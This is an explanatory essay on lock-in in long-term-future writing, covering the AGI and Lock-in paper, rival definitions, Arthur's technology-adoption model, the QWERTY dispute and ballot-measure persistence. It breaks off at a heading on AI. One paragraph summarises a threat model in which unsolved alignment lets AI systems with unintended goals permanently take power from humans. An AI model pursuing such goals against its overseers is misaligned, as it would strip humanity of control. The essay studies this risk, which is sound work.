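# Lock-in and the long-term future: how arrangements become permanent and how to assess them

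## What did Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim about the long-term future?

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event that fixes some important feature of the world, such as who holds power or what the powerful value, so that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Life on Earth could last for millions of years, and life that had spread into space could plausibly last for trillions. No government or creed has lasted nearly that long. Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged, but they grew old and died, lost wars or fell to revolts, and their successors changed course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible to remove these causes of change.

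The idea was older than the paper. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of blog essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, conceded that this part of the case was thin, since it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, dated July of that year, went over the arguments on whether an AI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. Parts of the 2022 paper grew out of a report that Riedel had begun at Open Philanthropy but left unfinished. Lukas Finnveden was the lead author and did most of the work as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of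 Humanity Institute. Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas. Finnveden and colleagues posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in October 2022. It is now on the website of Forethought, a research group that started in 2024, with a release date of October 2023, so readers can easily mistake it for a later work.

### Five views of the future

Finnveden and colleagues begin with five things a person might believe about what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years:

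- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
- Darwinian pressure will decide the matter. Intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve rapidly toward whatever reproduces best.
- Moral reflection will reliably bring intelligent beings to one particular "higher" goal, for instance making all creatures as happy as possible.
- The future will never become predictable. At no point will it be possible to foretell what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years.
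- It is possible to make many features of society stable for millions or trillions of years, and to do so in many different forms. What civilisation does in the long run therefore depends on what happens early on.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold the last view, that some of the most important features of the future are open today and could become settled "relatively soon" compared with the trillions of years that life could last. If instead extinction, Darwinian evolution or moral convergence is bound to win, the end point is already settled and people alive now can at most change the route to it. If the future stays unpredictable for ever, nothing will ever be settled, and people can't foresee any lasting effect of what they do now.

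These views are less directly opposed than they appear in the list. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that many kinds of stability are possible, and that is compatible with a strong tendency toward extinction or toward a galaxy of efficient reproducers. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely. They accept that someone could reasonably argue that extinction, Darwinian evolution or moral convergence is the probable outcome, though they reject the idea that any of these is inevitable.

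Karnofsky had earlier described three kinds of long-run future, which correspond to part of this list. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, competition persists and has a predictable result, with the most productive and aggressive beings filling the galaxy and doing little except gathering resources. In the third, the world stays truly dynamic, with important events that nobody could foresee. Karnofsky added, as the five-way list does not, that the dynamic world might exist only because someone had deliberately put measures in place to prevent the other two. In that case, even an open future would result from an early decision. This would not apply if societies stay unpredictable without such measures.

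### The three assertions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main claim is that AGI will make it technologically feasible to build long-lived institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals. "Institution" means any lasting organisation with goals, from a state to a system of cooperating AIs. Finnveden and colleagues break the claim into three assertions, all conditional on AGI being available.

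Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that people will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information. For most of history, people could pass on their values only by teaching the next generation, which corrupted them along the way. Writing helped, but a text holds little. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral problems raised by new technology, because they did not write down enough of their views. Whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain that would think and respond as that person would, could preserve far more. Later generations could ask it about cases that an institution's founders had never imagined. If emulation never arrives, a specially designed AI could do the same job after long conversations with the founders about how to interpret their wishes in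 awkward cases. Either method could be used to specify that civilisation should make its decisions democratically, that certain weapons of mass destruction stay banned, that everyone reveres a particular religion, or that the institution does whatever some group of people would have wanted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also claimed that, with enough investment, it will be feasible to develop AI-based institutions that would, with high probability, pursue stored goals competently and faithfully. At present an institution can delegate its work only to people, who also want other things, such as status or their own survival. AI systems could take over every task on which the institution's survival depends. Their loyalty would depend on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The authors acknowledged that alignment was unsolved when they wrote, and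 that people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. They suspected that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution.

They add that the institution continues until something outside stops it or its own values imply that it should stop. The second condition makes the claim broader than it may look. For example, an institution whose goal was to carry out election results would change its policies after each election and still be faithful to that goal.

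The remaining claim is that an institution of this kind could withstand outside threats if most of the world's leading economic and military powers jointly founded it and armed it well enough to fend off attackers. It could then pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Such an institution is close to a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. Either a democratic world government or a dictatorship could meet that definition.

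Karnofsky had identified military competition between societies as the source of change that better technology seemed least likely to remove, since technologically advanced governments could still attack one another. Finnveden and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the great powers have ended this competition by agreement, and then ask what could dislodge the resulting institution. They conclude that very little could, apart from an encounter with a powerful alien civilisation, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical upheaval on the scale of the universe. A reader who thinks the great powers would never make such an agreement can accept this conditional claim and still expect no lock-in of this kind.

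Together, these claims would weaken the case that the outcomes in most of the rival views are inevitable. An institution whose goal was human survival could protect humanity for millions of years. One that controlled all the territory within reach could stop groups that reproduced faster from taking over, and one that reliably pursued a known goal would be predictable at least in the respects the goal covered.

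Moral convergence is a harder objection to answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that all institutions that keep doing serious philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, wherever they started. In that case, institutions could stabilise many different sets of values only by refusing to pursue some lines of inquiry. The three hope that few institutions would do this, but their claim about the variety of possible futures would depend on the ones that did.

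### What the argument assumes about AI

The argument requires AI only about as capable as a human. Finnveden and colleagues leave superintelligence aside because human-level intelligence is better understood and greater intelligence does not seem important to their case. It matters more that AI systems are software. An institution can copy them, store them in many places and restore them to an earlier state, and they need not age. The definition of AGI can also be somewhat loose, since an AI that could do all cognitive tasks and all economically relevant robotic tasks would be enough, and the argument may need even less.

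Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that extreme stability might not be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, because developing AI with the right stabilising characteristics could take additional time. They call technology feasible if one could reasonably expect well-resourced actors to develop it when they wanted to invest in stability, which is a stronger standard than being conceivable. They also think AGI may not be necessary, since AI well below human level in some areas might suffice, as might the right combination of other technologies. Evidence that full AGI is a long way off would therefore at most delay the date when extreme stability becomes feasible, without refuting their conclusion.

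Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly describe future AI systems as agents, individuals with goals who deal with one another somewhat as people do. They do this partly for convenience. Human society is proof that agent-like beings can form institutions, and the comparison helps readers picture how AI systems might interact. They accept that future AI could instead be a mass of computation with few distinct individuals.

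A sceptic is most likely to attack the assumption that alignment can be solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if nobody solves it, and companies and governments keep building more AI systems with greater abilities, humans could permanently lose power to systems with goals nobody intended. They do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after such a takeover. If they are right about where failed alignment leads, showing that alignment is impossible would refute the claim that people could choose what to make permanent, but it would not show that regimes would continue to come and go as they do now.

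### Feasible, likely and good

Whether lock-in is feasible, whether it is likely and whether it would be good are separate questions, and the paper is mainly about feasibility. In an example from Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a community of emulated people lives in a virtual environment on a server. Their government turns authoritarian, and its head gains access to the environment's source code and rewrites it so that whenever someone else is about to take power, the software blocks the action or resets everything to an earlier state. This looks feasible if such people can exist at all, but how many rulers would want to do it, or would get the chance, is a separate question. The result could also be good or bad, since a community could use the same mechanism to make sure that no dictator ever took power.

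Finnveden and colleagues say they are not arguing that the future is necessarily very contingent from where people stand today. Perhaps almost nobody would found an institution with a goal that the founders could not later change. Perhaps most people, given long enough to think, would come to fairly similar ideas about what is good. The means of fixing many different futures would then exist, but it would matter much less who controlled them.

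The other disclaimer makes lock-in more of a concern. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not argue that extreme stability would take a great deal of deliberate effort. They use a singleton and elaborate safeguards to show that stability is feasible in at least those circumstances, and they think less might be enough. The world's values might even settle by default once no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems could serve any goal cheaply and equally well.

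The claim that stability is feasible also leaves open how much a society would have to give up for it, which could be a lot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, partly because a civilisation could achieve it through complete stagnation, giving up economic growth and new technology. Few people would choose that. For predicting what will happen, it matters a good deal whether a society could have stability along with most of the other things it wants.

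Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still thought it was worth establishing that such stability is possible. Stable institutions could pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential, if they enforced badly chosen, overly rigid values. But some kinds of stability may also be needed to protect humane values or liberal democracy in the long run. Since the methods seem to work for almost any goal, it looks possible to influence the far future significantly, which they saw as a reason to think carefully about how to use that influence. They found it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building one might require some of the same procedures as locking in a narrow doctrine.

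## What does it mean for something to be locked in?

Writers on the long-term future have offered several conflicting definitions of lock-in. An institution that resisted every source of change except voting, for example, would be locked in under some definitions but not others. Economists use the term more narrowly, for technologies that stay in the market after better ones appear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their definition on stability, which they explain with an unusual notion of probability.

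### Stability, and who judges it

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, but they don't set a number for the probability or the duration. This is a demanding standard. A hypothetical institution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing in each century would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce that risk to about one in 95,000 per century.

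It also matters whose probability this is. If it were what somebody believes, a society would become locked in as soon as someone thought it was. Finnveden said in a February 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters that he wanted to avoid this result. Fully objective probability is also a problem if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, because every outcome would then already have a probability of one or zero, and no event could lock anything in.

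Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore use what they call pseudo-objective probability, the forecast that a hyper-informed observer would make after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This observer knows far more than anyone alive about how such civilisations tend to turn out, but still has to treat some effectively unpredictable processes as random, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

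This means someone can be uncertain about stability itself. Suppose a state hands its defence to AI systems, and nobody can tell whether the design is sound. If it is sound, the observer would give the state a 99% chance of lasting a million years. If it has a hidden flaw, the observer would say 1%. Someone who thinks the two equally likely can say that the state is 50% likely to be very stable. But if even the observer gave the state a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would not be stable.

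Nobody has the observer's evidence, so a feature could become locked in, or have been settled all along, without anyone noticing. For example, if moral reflection always led civilisations to the same goal, the observer would know this from earlier cases, even while people on Earth went on arguing about it.

Stability can also be partial. An institution might be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For example, voters might be able to amend a constitution that no coup, invasion or software fault could alter. The observer could then be confident that the same voting procedure would exist in ten thousand years, but have no idea what the laws would be.

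### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event that happens at a particular time. Before that time, how some feature will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain. Afterwards, it is significantly less uncertain, and far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. They use the term mostly for features that are at least somewhat important to humanity's long-term future.

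In the interview, Finnveden gave a simpler definition, "predictable stability", under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The paper's definition is broader because the outcome need not exist yet. An event can settle how something will eventually turn out even if much still has to happen first.

Human extinction counts as lock-in because it settles whether there will be humans in the far future, but it might leave other questions open. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If he is right, human extinction would do much more to settle who lives on Earth than whether there is a civilisation here. A claim about lock-in is therefore incomplete unless it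 specifies which feature is locked in.

In the paper's other example, many independent groups set out into space in different directions, and global coordination, for instance under a singleton, becomes permanently infeasible. This locks in the absence of coordination without a catastrophe or a ruler. The groups' values could keep changing, and the groups could grow less and less alike.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially concerned with what they call global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset of those values, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt any others. Two rival powers could still hold different values from the subset indefinitely.

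Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for shorter periods of at least millions of years, if they substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is. For instance, values might stay fixed for a billion years, until a civilisation from Earth met aliens.

### An illustration with ten value systems

Suppose an observer gives each of ten value systems a 10% chance of ending up guiding all the powerful actors in a civilisation. Then the two strongest states, which hold different values, sign a treaty that shuts out everyone else. The observer now gives those two states' value systems a 49% chance each, and the other eight 0.25% each.

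Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, gives the size of the change. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before the treaty, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Afterwards it is about 1.18 bits, with about 1.01 from the two leading systems and 0.17 from the other eight. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.3 equally likely options. It seems natural to call this lock-in, even though nobody can say which of the two leading systems will win.

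Other events could reduce the uncertainty by more or less. If an event ruled out two systems and left the other eight equally likely, the entropy would fall only to 3 bits. If it gave one system a 99% chance and the other nine shared the remaining 1%, the entropy would fall to about 0.11 bits. The reduction becomes "significant" somewhere between these, but neither the definition nor the arithmetic gives a threshold.

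The civilisation could also keep changing after the treaty. Suppose one of the two leading systems is a fixed religious code and the other is a commitment to do whatever the citizens vote for. If the second prevailed, laws and leaders could change every few years for as long as the civilisation lasted.

Entropy doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ in value. If one of the ten systems would lead to a future worth 100 units and the others to futures worth nothing, the treaty would raise the expected value of the future from 10 to 49 if the good system is one of the two leading ones, and lower it to 0.25 if not. But if all ten systems were equally good, the treaty would reduce the entropy by just as much without changing the expected value. The size of a lock-in event is therefore a poor guide to how much is at stake.

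### Definitions based on being unable to change

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses lock-in to explain existential catastrophe. He describes lock-in as making key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change". For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it is locked into a bad set of futures. That could mean extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

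Ord divides these dystopias into three kinds, according to how many of the people living in them want them. The wiki entry *Dystopia*, on the EA Forum, illustrates each:

- **Undesired dystopia.** Nobody wants this world, but people can't coordinate to change it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule. All the citizens hate the system, and each of them keeps to it out of fear of the others.
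- **Enforced dystopia.** A small group wants this world and imposes it on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- **Desired dystopia.** People want the world they have, but they are misguided and it falls far short of what they could have achieved. Bostrom described a technologically advanced society in which none of the beings are conscious. They might insist that their lives are worth living, but on many theories of welfare they would have none.

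"Almost impossible to change" describes the first kind well, but its meaning is less clear for the other two. The rulers in an enforced dystopia could change things tomorrow if they wanted to, and perhaps the inhabitants of a desired dystopia could too. To apply the phrase, one has to say whose abilities matter and what options they have.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected Ord's definition for this reason. Much of their argument concerns AI systems designed to have particular stable preferences. An AI built to protect a constitution might be technically able to rewrite it but never do so. Finnveden saw little sense, in that setting, in sharply distinguishing between not wanting to change something and not being able to. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Value lock-in* has the same problem, since it defines value lock-in as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no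 longer be altered".

Applying Ord's categories also requires a view about what is valuable, because he was describing catastrophes. A classical utilitarian might see a dystopia in a world where everyone lives as well as today's most privileged people but something enormously better is permanently ruled out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition is neutral about value, so two people who disagree about whether such a world is good could still agree that it is locked in.

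### Definitions based on persistence

Other writers define lock-in by how long something lasts. In Riedel's 2021 notes, as the research organisation Formation Research summarises them, values are locked in when there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life originating on Earth. This definition describes one important case precisely but leaves out others that the 2022 paper covers, such as extinction, which involves no singleton, and uncoordinated space colonisation, which makes one impossible.

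According to Formation Research, MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* defines lock-in as a situation in which one ideology, value system or set of ideologies takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. This definition does not require a singleton. MacAskill also wrote that a ruling ideology could in principle last as long as civilisation does, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

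The book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may then cool and set. MacAskill thought history showed a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), a critical discussion of the book, lists this pattern and the claim that society is relatively plastic now among the contentious claims on which the book's argument depends. A reader can doubt both and still accept the definition, which only describes what lock-in would be.

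Formation Research wanted a definition that researchers could use with data, so it counts a feature as locked in if it remains stable, within reasonable error bounds, from one time to another much later. The Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza qualify, even though some of their bricks and grains of sand have moved. Researchers would set the error bounds for each study, and to study something like values they would need a measurable variable to represent them. Formation Research distinguishes lock-in it considers harmful from lock-in that is positive or neutral, and gives the temperature of the Earth as an example of neutral lock-in.

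This is easier to apply than a forecast by an imaginary observer, but it measures something different. A monument may have survived by luck, even though an informed observer at the time would have expected it to fall. An event might also have already settled the next million years, with no long record of stability yet to measure. "A long time" can also mean very different periods. Formation Research gives the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini as past examples of lock-in, and Hitler's lasted 12 years. In a later post, *Here Are The Pathways*, the organisation's founder specified centuries, millennia or longer, conceded that the definition was still "a bit vague", and suggested that a newer term of MacAskill's might be more precise.

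### MacAskill's alternative, persistent path-dependence

That term is persistent path-dependence, from MacAskill's 2025 essay. To qualify, an effect has to meet three conditions. It could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently. We can expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it should change our estimate of the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future. In the example with ten value systems, the treaty would fail the last condition if all ten were equally good.

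MacAskill had come to think that persistence was hard to use as a definition of lock-in. One could model a locked-in society as being in an absorbing state of a Markov process, where the chance of moving to each new state depends only on the present one. An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. But whether a society counts as locked in then depends on how finely the states are divided. If the divisions are too coarse, a varied and pleasant utopia counts as locked in merely because it remains a utopia for thousands of years. If they are too fine, a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust doesn't count, because its state keeps changing.

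Definitions based on persistence can also miss events that matter for the long-term future. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of aligned superintelligence. In either case, the system of government might eventually change so much that nothing recognisable survives, but which country became dominant could still affect how good the future is expected to be.

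MacAskill calls Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition the best he knows, but he thinks it basically describes a large amount of predictable path-dependence. There is no sharp threshold between this and smaller amounts, because the definition relies on "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it, and neither has a precise cutoff. He uses "lock-in" only as a simplification, because the term caused a lot of confusion in drafts of the essay and risked making readers underestimate how much they could do to change civilisation's trajectory without locking anything in completely.

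The 2022 definition lacks a boundary, but so do plenty of useful words, so this doesn't seem a serious objection. It does mean that the question of whether some event "really" was lock-in may have no answer. One could usefully ask instead how far the event narrowed the range of outcomes and how much those outcomes differ in value.

### Two hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly on whether lock-in includes cases where rulers could change course but never will, or where a society has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind.

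| Definition | Rulers who never will | Thoughtful society |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden and colleagues | Locked in | Locked in, if its values were uncertain before |
| Ord | Unclear, since the rulers are able to change course | Not locked in, since it is able to change |
| Riedel | Locked in, if they rule through an AGI singleton with stable values | Locked in on the same condition |
| MacAskill in 2022 | Locked in, if one ideology or set of ideologies stays in control | Locked in on the same condition |
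| Formation Research | Locked in, once stable for long enough | Locked in, once stable for long enough |
| MacAskill in 2025 | Persistently path-dependent, if another outcome was possible and the difference matters | The same |

MacAskill regards the rulers as a central case that any idea of lock-in should cover. This seems right, because an option the rulers will never take does not improve their subjects' prospects. But the argument holds only if they will in fact never take it. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later give up power or reflect extensively on what to do with it, so a dictatorship would not necessarily reduce the future to a single path. He thinks such reflection would be less likely under a dictator than in an open society, because a dictator need never hear an opposing view.

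Ord's definition works better for the thoughtful society. It seems odd to call people locked in when they have considered the alternatives carefully and would still listen to a new one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition doesn't distinguish this society from one in which somebody has rashly locked in a current best guess about what the world should look like. The observer would predict little change in both.

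MacAskill's newer term helps a little, because it draws attention to whether the values that persist are good. It also excludes a conclusion that any reflective society would have reached, since that outcome could not easily have been different. The 2022 definition excludes such a conclusion too, because the observer would have predicted it. But neither helps if reflective societies can settle on different values.

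The rulers and the thoughtful society differ in how they would respond to a good reason to change. Going back to ability would not capture this difference, since both are equally able to change course. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over some long period a rash regime has a 50% chance of hearing a strong argument against its values and, if it hears one, a 2% chance of acting on it. A thoughtful society has already heard most of the arguments, so it has only a 2% chance of hearing a strong new one, but a 50% chance of acting on it if it does. The observer would give each a 1% chance of changing for this reason.

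## How do technologies and institutions come to sustain themselves?

In the 1980s economists began to use "lock-in" to describe a technology or practice that stays in use without anyone enforcing it. People keep to it because other people do, or because they would lose more than they gained by changing. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. Once enough more of them happen to use one side, the other becomes too dangerous, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side from knowing what the drivers wanted, and it need not be the better one.

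### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this idea into a model, which most readers encountered in a 1989 article in the *Economic Journal*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time as their old machines wear out, and each must immediately choose A or B and then keep it. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B.

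Both types also care how many people have already chosen each technology. Designs may improve as people gain experience with them, or users may benefit from being compatible with one another. A railway, for instance, gets more out of a track gauge when more of the connecting railways use it, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains. If m people have already bought A and n have bought B, the payoffs are:

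| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aᵣ + r·m | bᵣ + r·n |
| Type S | aₛ + s·m | bₛ + s·n |

Here r and s are the value that each earlier buyer adds, aᵣ is larger than bᵣ, and bₛ is larger than aₛ. A type S buyer will give up B and choose A when

m − n > (bₛ − aₛ)/s

and a type R buyer will give up A when

n − m > (aᵣ − bᵣ)/r

Once the lead passes either threshold, both types of buyer choose the same technology. Every sale then increases the lead, so no later buyer has a reason to choose the other one.

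Suppose, with invented numbers, that type R buyers prefer technology A and type S buyers prefer technology B. Each buyer values their preferred technology at $100 and the other at $65, plus $10 for each earlier buyer of that technology. A technology's lead outweighs a buyer's preference for the other once it exceeds 35/10, or 3.5 users, so a lead of four is enough. If the first eight buyers arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R, A's lead goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, and A ends up with six users to B's two. The ninth buyer is type S, but A is now worth $65 + $60 = $125 to that buyer, and B only $100 + $20 = $120. The buyer chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards.

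Before that point, A's lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a Markov process with two absorbing states, one for each winner. In the numerical example, when A's lead is d, its chance of winning is (d + 4)/8. This chance starts at 50%, then rises to 62.5% if the first buyer is type R or falls to 37.5% if the first buyer is type S. The contest lasts 16 purchases on average. Because A and B are equally good and equally popular, only the order in which people's old machines wore out determines the winner.

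A small subsidy will soon be too little to reverse the result. After another 100 sales, A has 106 users, and a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than $1,005 to choose it.

The result depends on returns that keep rising as more people adopt a technology. If each technology became less attractive as more people used it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, the two would share the market about equally. Arthur also noted that if the gains from extra users level off, both technologies can survive. The model leaves out other things that matter in real markets. Its buyers can't delay their choice and don't try to predict what later buyers will do, and no company owns A or B and can set its price.

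The economists Liebowitz and Margolis concentrated on these omissions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They examined an example of Arthur's in which all buyers are alike. The first buyer gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone once more than thirty people used it. Each buyer takes A, so B never gets started. They replied that if buyers know these payoffs, and each gains as later buyers join, they can all choose B from the beginning. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A was a sensible decision that turned out badly. If only an investor knows them, the investor can buy B, sell it at a loss to the first customers and recover the money later.

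This reply is persuasive where somebody can own the better alternative. It is weaker for a rule of the road or a constitution, because nobody can buy the rights to one and charge for the improvement. It also addresses only whether an arrangement is wasteful, and an arrangement can owe its survival to an early accident even if it is no worse than the alternatives.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual real-world example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced it to a mechanical fault. In the typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes developed from 1867, the metal bars carrying the letters, called typebars, tended to clash and jam, and Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce this. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Sales were poor, and David estimated that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of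 the 1880s. Rivals soon brought out machines with other layouts. Some had no typebars to jam, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY too.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Changing a machine's layout was cheap for manufacturers, but retraining a typist was expensive, so it paid manufacturers to adapt their machines to the typists.

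David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. His main evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The experiments supposedly showed that the Navy would recover the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy experiment in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout and went from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the Navy compared single first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut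 the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and by one account ran the experiment himself.

In the 1950s, Earle Strong carried out a careful test of Dvorak's keyboard layout for the US government. Ten typists retrained on it for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching. His test suited the government's decision about whether to retrain experienced staff, but it is less informative about which layout a beginner should learn. On that question, Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that found differences of only a few percentage points.

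There is also evidence that QWERTY was a good design for its time. For *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay counted how often two letters on neighbouring typebars, the ones most likely to jam, came together in *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington, QWERTY produced such a pair about once every 860 words. An alphabetical layout would have produced one every 14 words, and Dvorak's layout one every 27.

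Kay's finding makes it harder to call QWERTY an accident, but it doesn't explain why people still use the layout on machines without typebars. David's account of typists and employers helps explain that. But there is no good evidence from this case that people have stayed with something much worse than the alternative. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory markets to test whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. This is roughly what one would expect, because people have more to gain from leaving a worse standard.

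### Institutions and energy systems

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's ideas to politics in a 2000 article, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. A new pension system or court has large set-up costs, which discourage people from replacing it. Officials and citizens learn to work with the institution they have. They also coordinate around it, as when workers save less because they expect a state pension. Pierson added that people who win power can use it to get more, which is not part of Arthur's model. For example, a governing party can redraw electoral districts in its own favour.

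Pierson expected these effects to matter more in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a bad institution may have no competitor, and it is often hard to tell how well it is doing. Politicians may not look beyond the next election, and people who write constitutions usually make them deliberately difficult to amend.

Gregory Unruh combined the technological and political arguments in a 1999 doctoral thesis that introduced the term "carbon lock-in". He wanted to explain why industrial economies kept burning fossil fuels when some cleaner technologies already made economic sense. He argued that the technologies and institutions had developed together. Cars need roads and refineries, governments regulate and support the whole system, and people choose homes and jobs expecting to drive, so each part makes the others harder to replace.

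Some of this persistence doesn't require increasing returns. As Liebowitz and Margolis point out, a firm will keep using old equipment while its running costs are below the full cost of new equipment. Suppose a new coal plant produces electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour, of which $35 pays for construction and $25 for operation, while a clean plant costs $40 in total. Nobody would build the coal plant now, but an owner who already has one pays only $25 to run it. The owner will close it when it wears out, when the full cost of clean power falls below $25, or when a carbon tax adds more than $15 per megawatt-hour to its costs.

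### How long policies last

Most claims about institutional persistence rest on case histories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an early decision from whatever caused the decision. A popular policy, for example, is more likely both to pass and to survive. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford, used a regression discontinuity design to compare US state ballot measures that had narrowly passed with ones that had narrowly failed (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He collected the histories of more than 800 policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900, and looked at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck largely determines which measures pass when the vote is that close, so later differences between the two groups are probably effects of the vote itself.

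A century after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap started larger and shrank mainly in the early decades, as supporters of failed measures got them passed later. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found similar second attempts in votes on land conservation. Municipalities where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passed.

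Freitas-Groff explains this persistence differently from Pierson. He found no evidence that policies build up their own support over time or that voters change their minds about them. The data best fit the idea that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that were likely to attract more interest later were also somewhat less persistent. If he is right, many of these laws survive because nobody is trying very hard to remove them, so we shouldn't infer that they could withstand a serious attempt.

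A 40-point difference after a hundred years is a large effect for a single close vote, but it is far from permanent. If narrowly passed policies kept disappearing at 20% a century, about 11% would be left after 1,000 years and about two in ten billion after 10,000. These estimates are probably too low, since the effect of the vote fades more slowly in later decades. But stability over a million years would require a rate of loss thousands of times lower, and the states and constitutions that keep these policies in force also end.

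### Applications to AI

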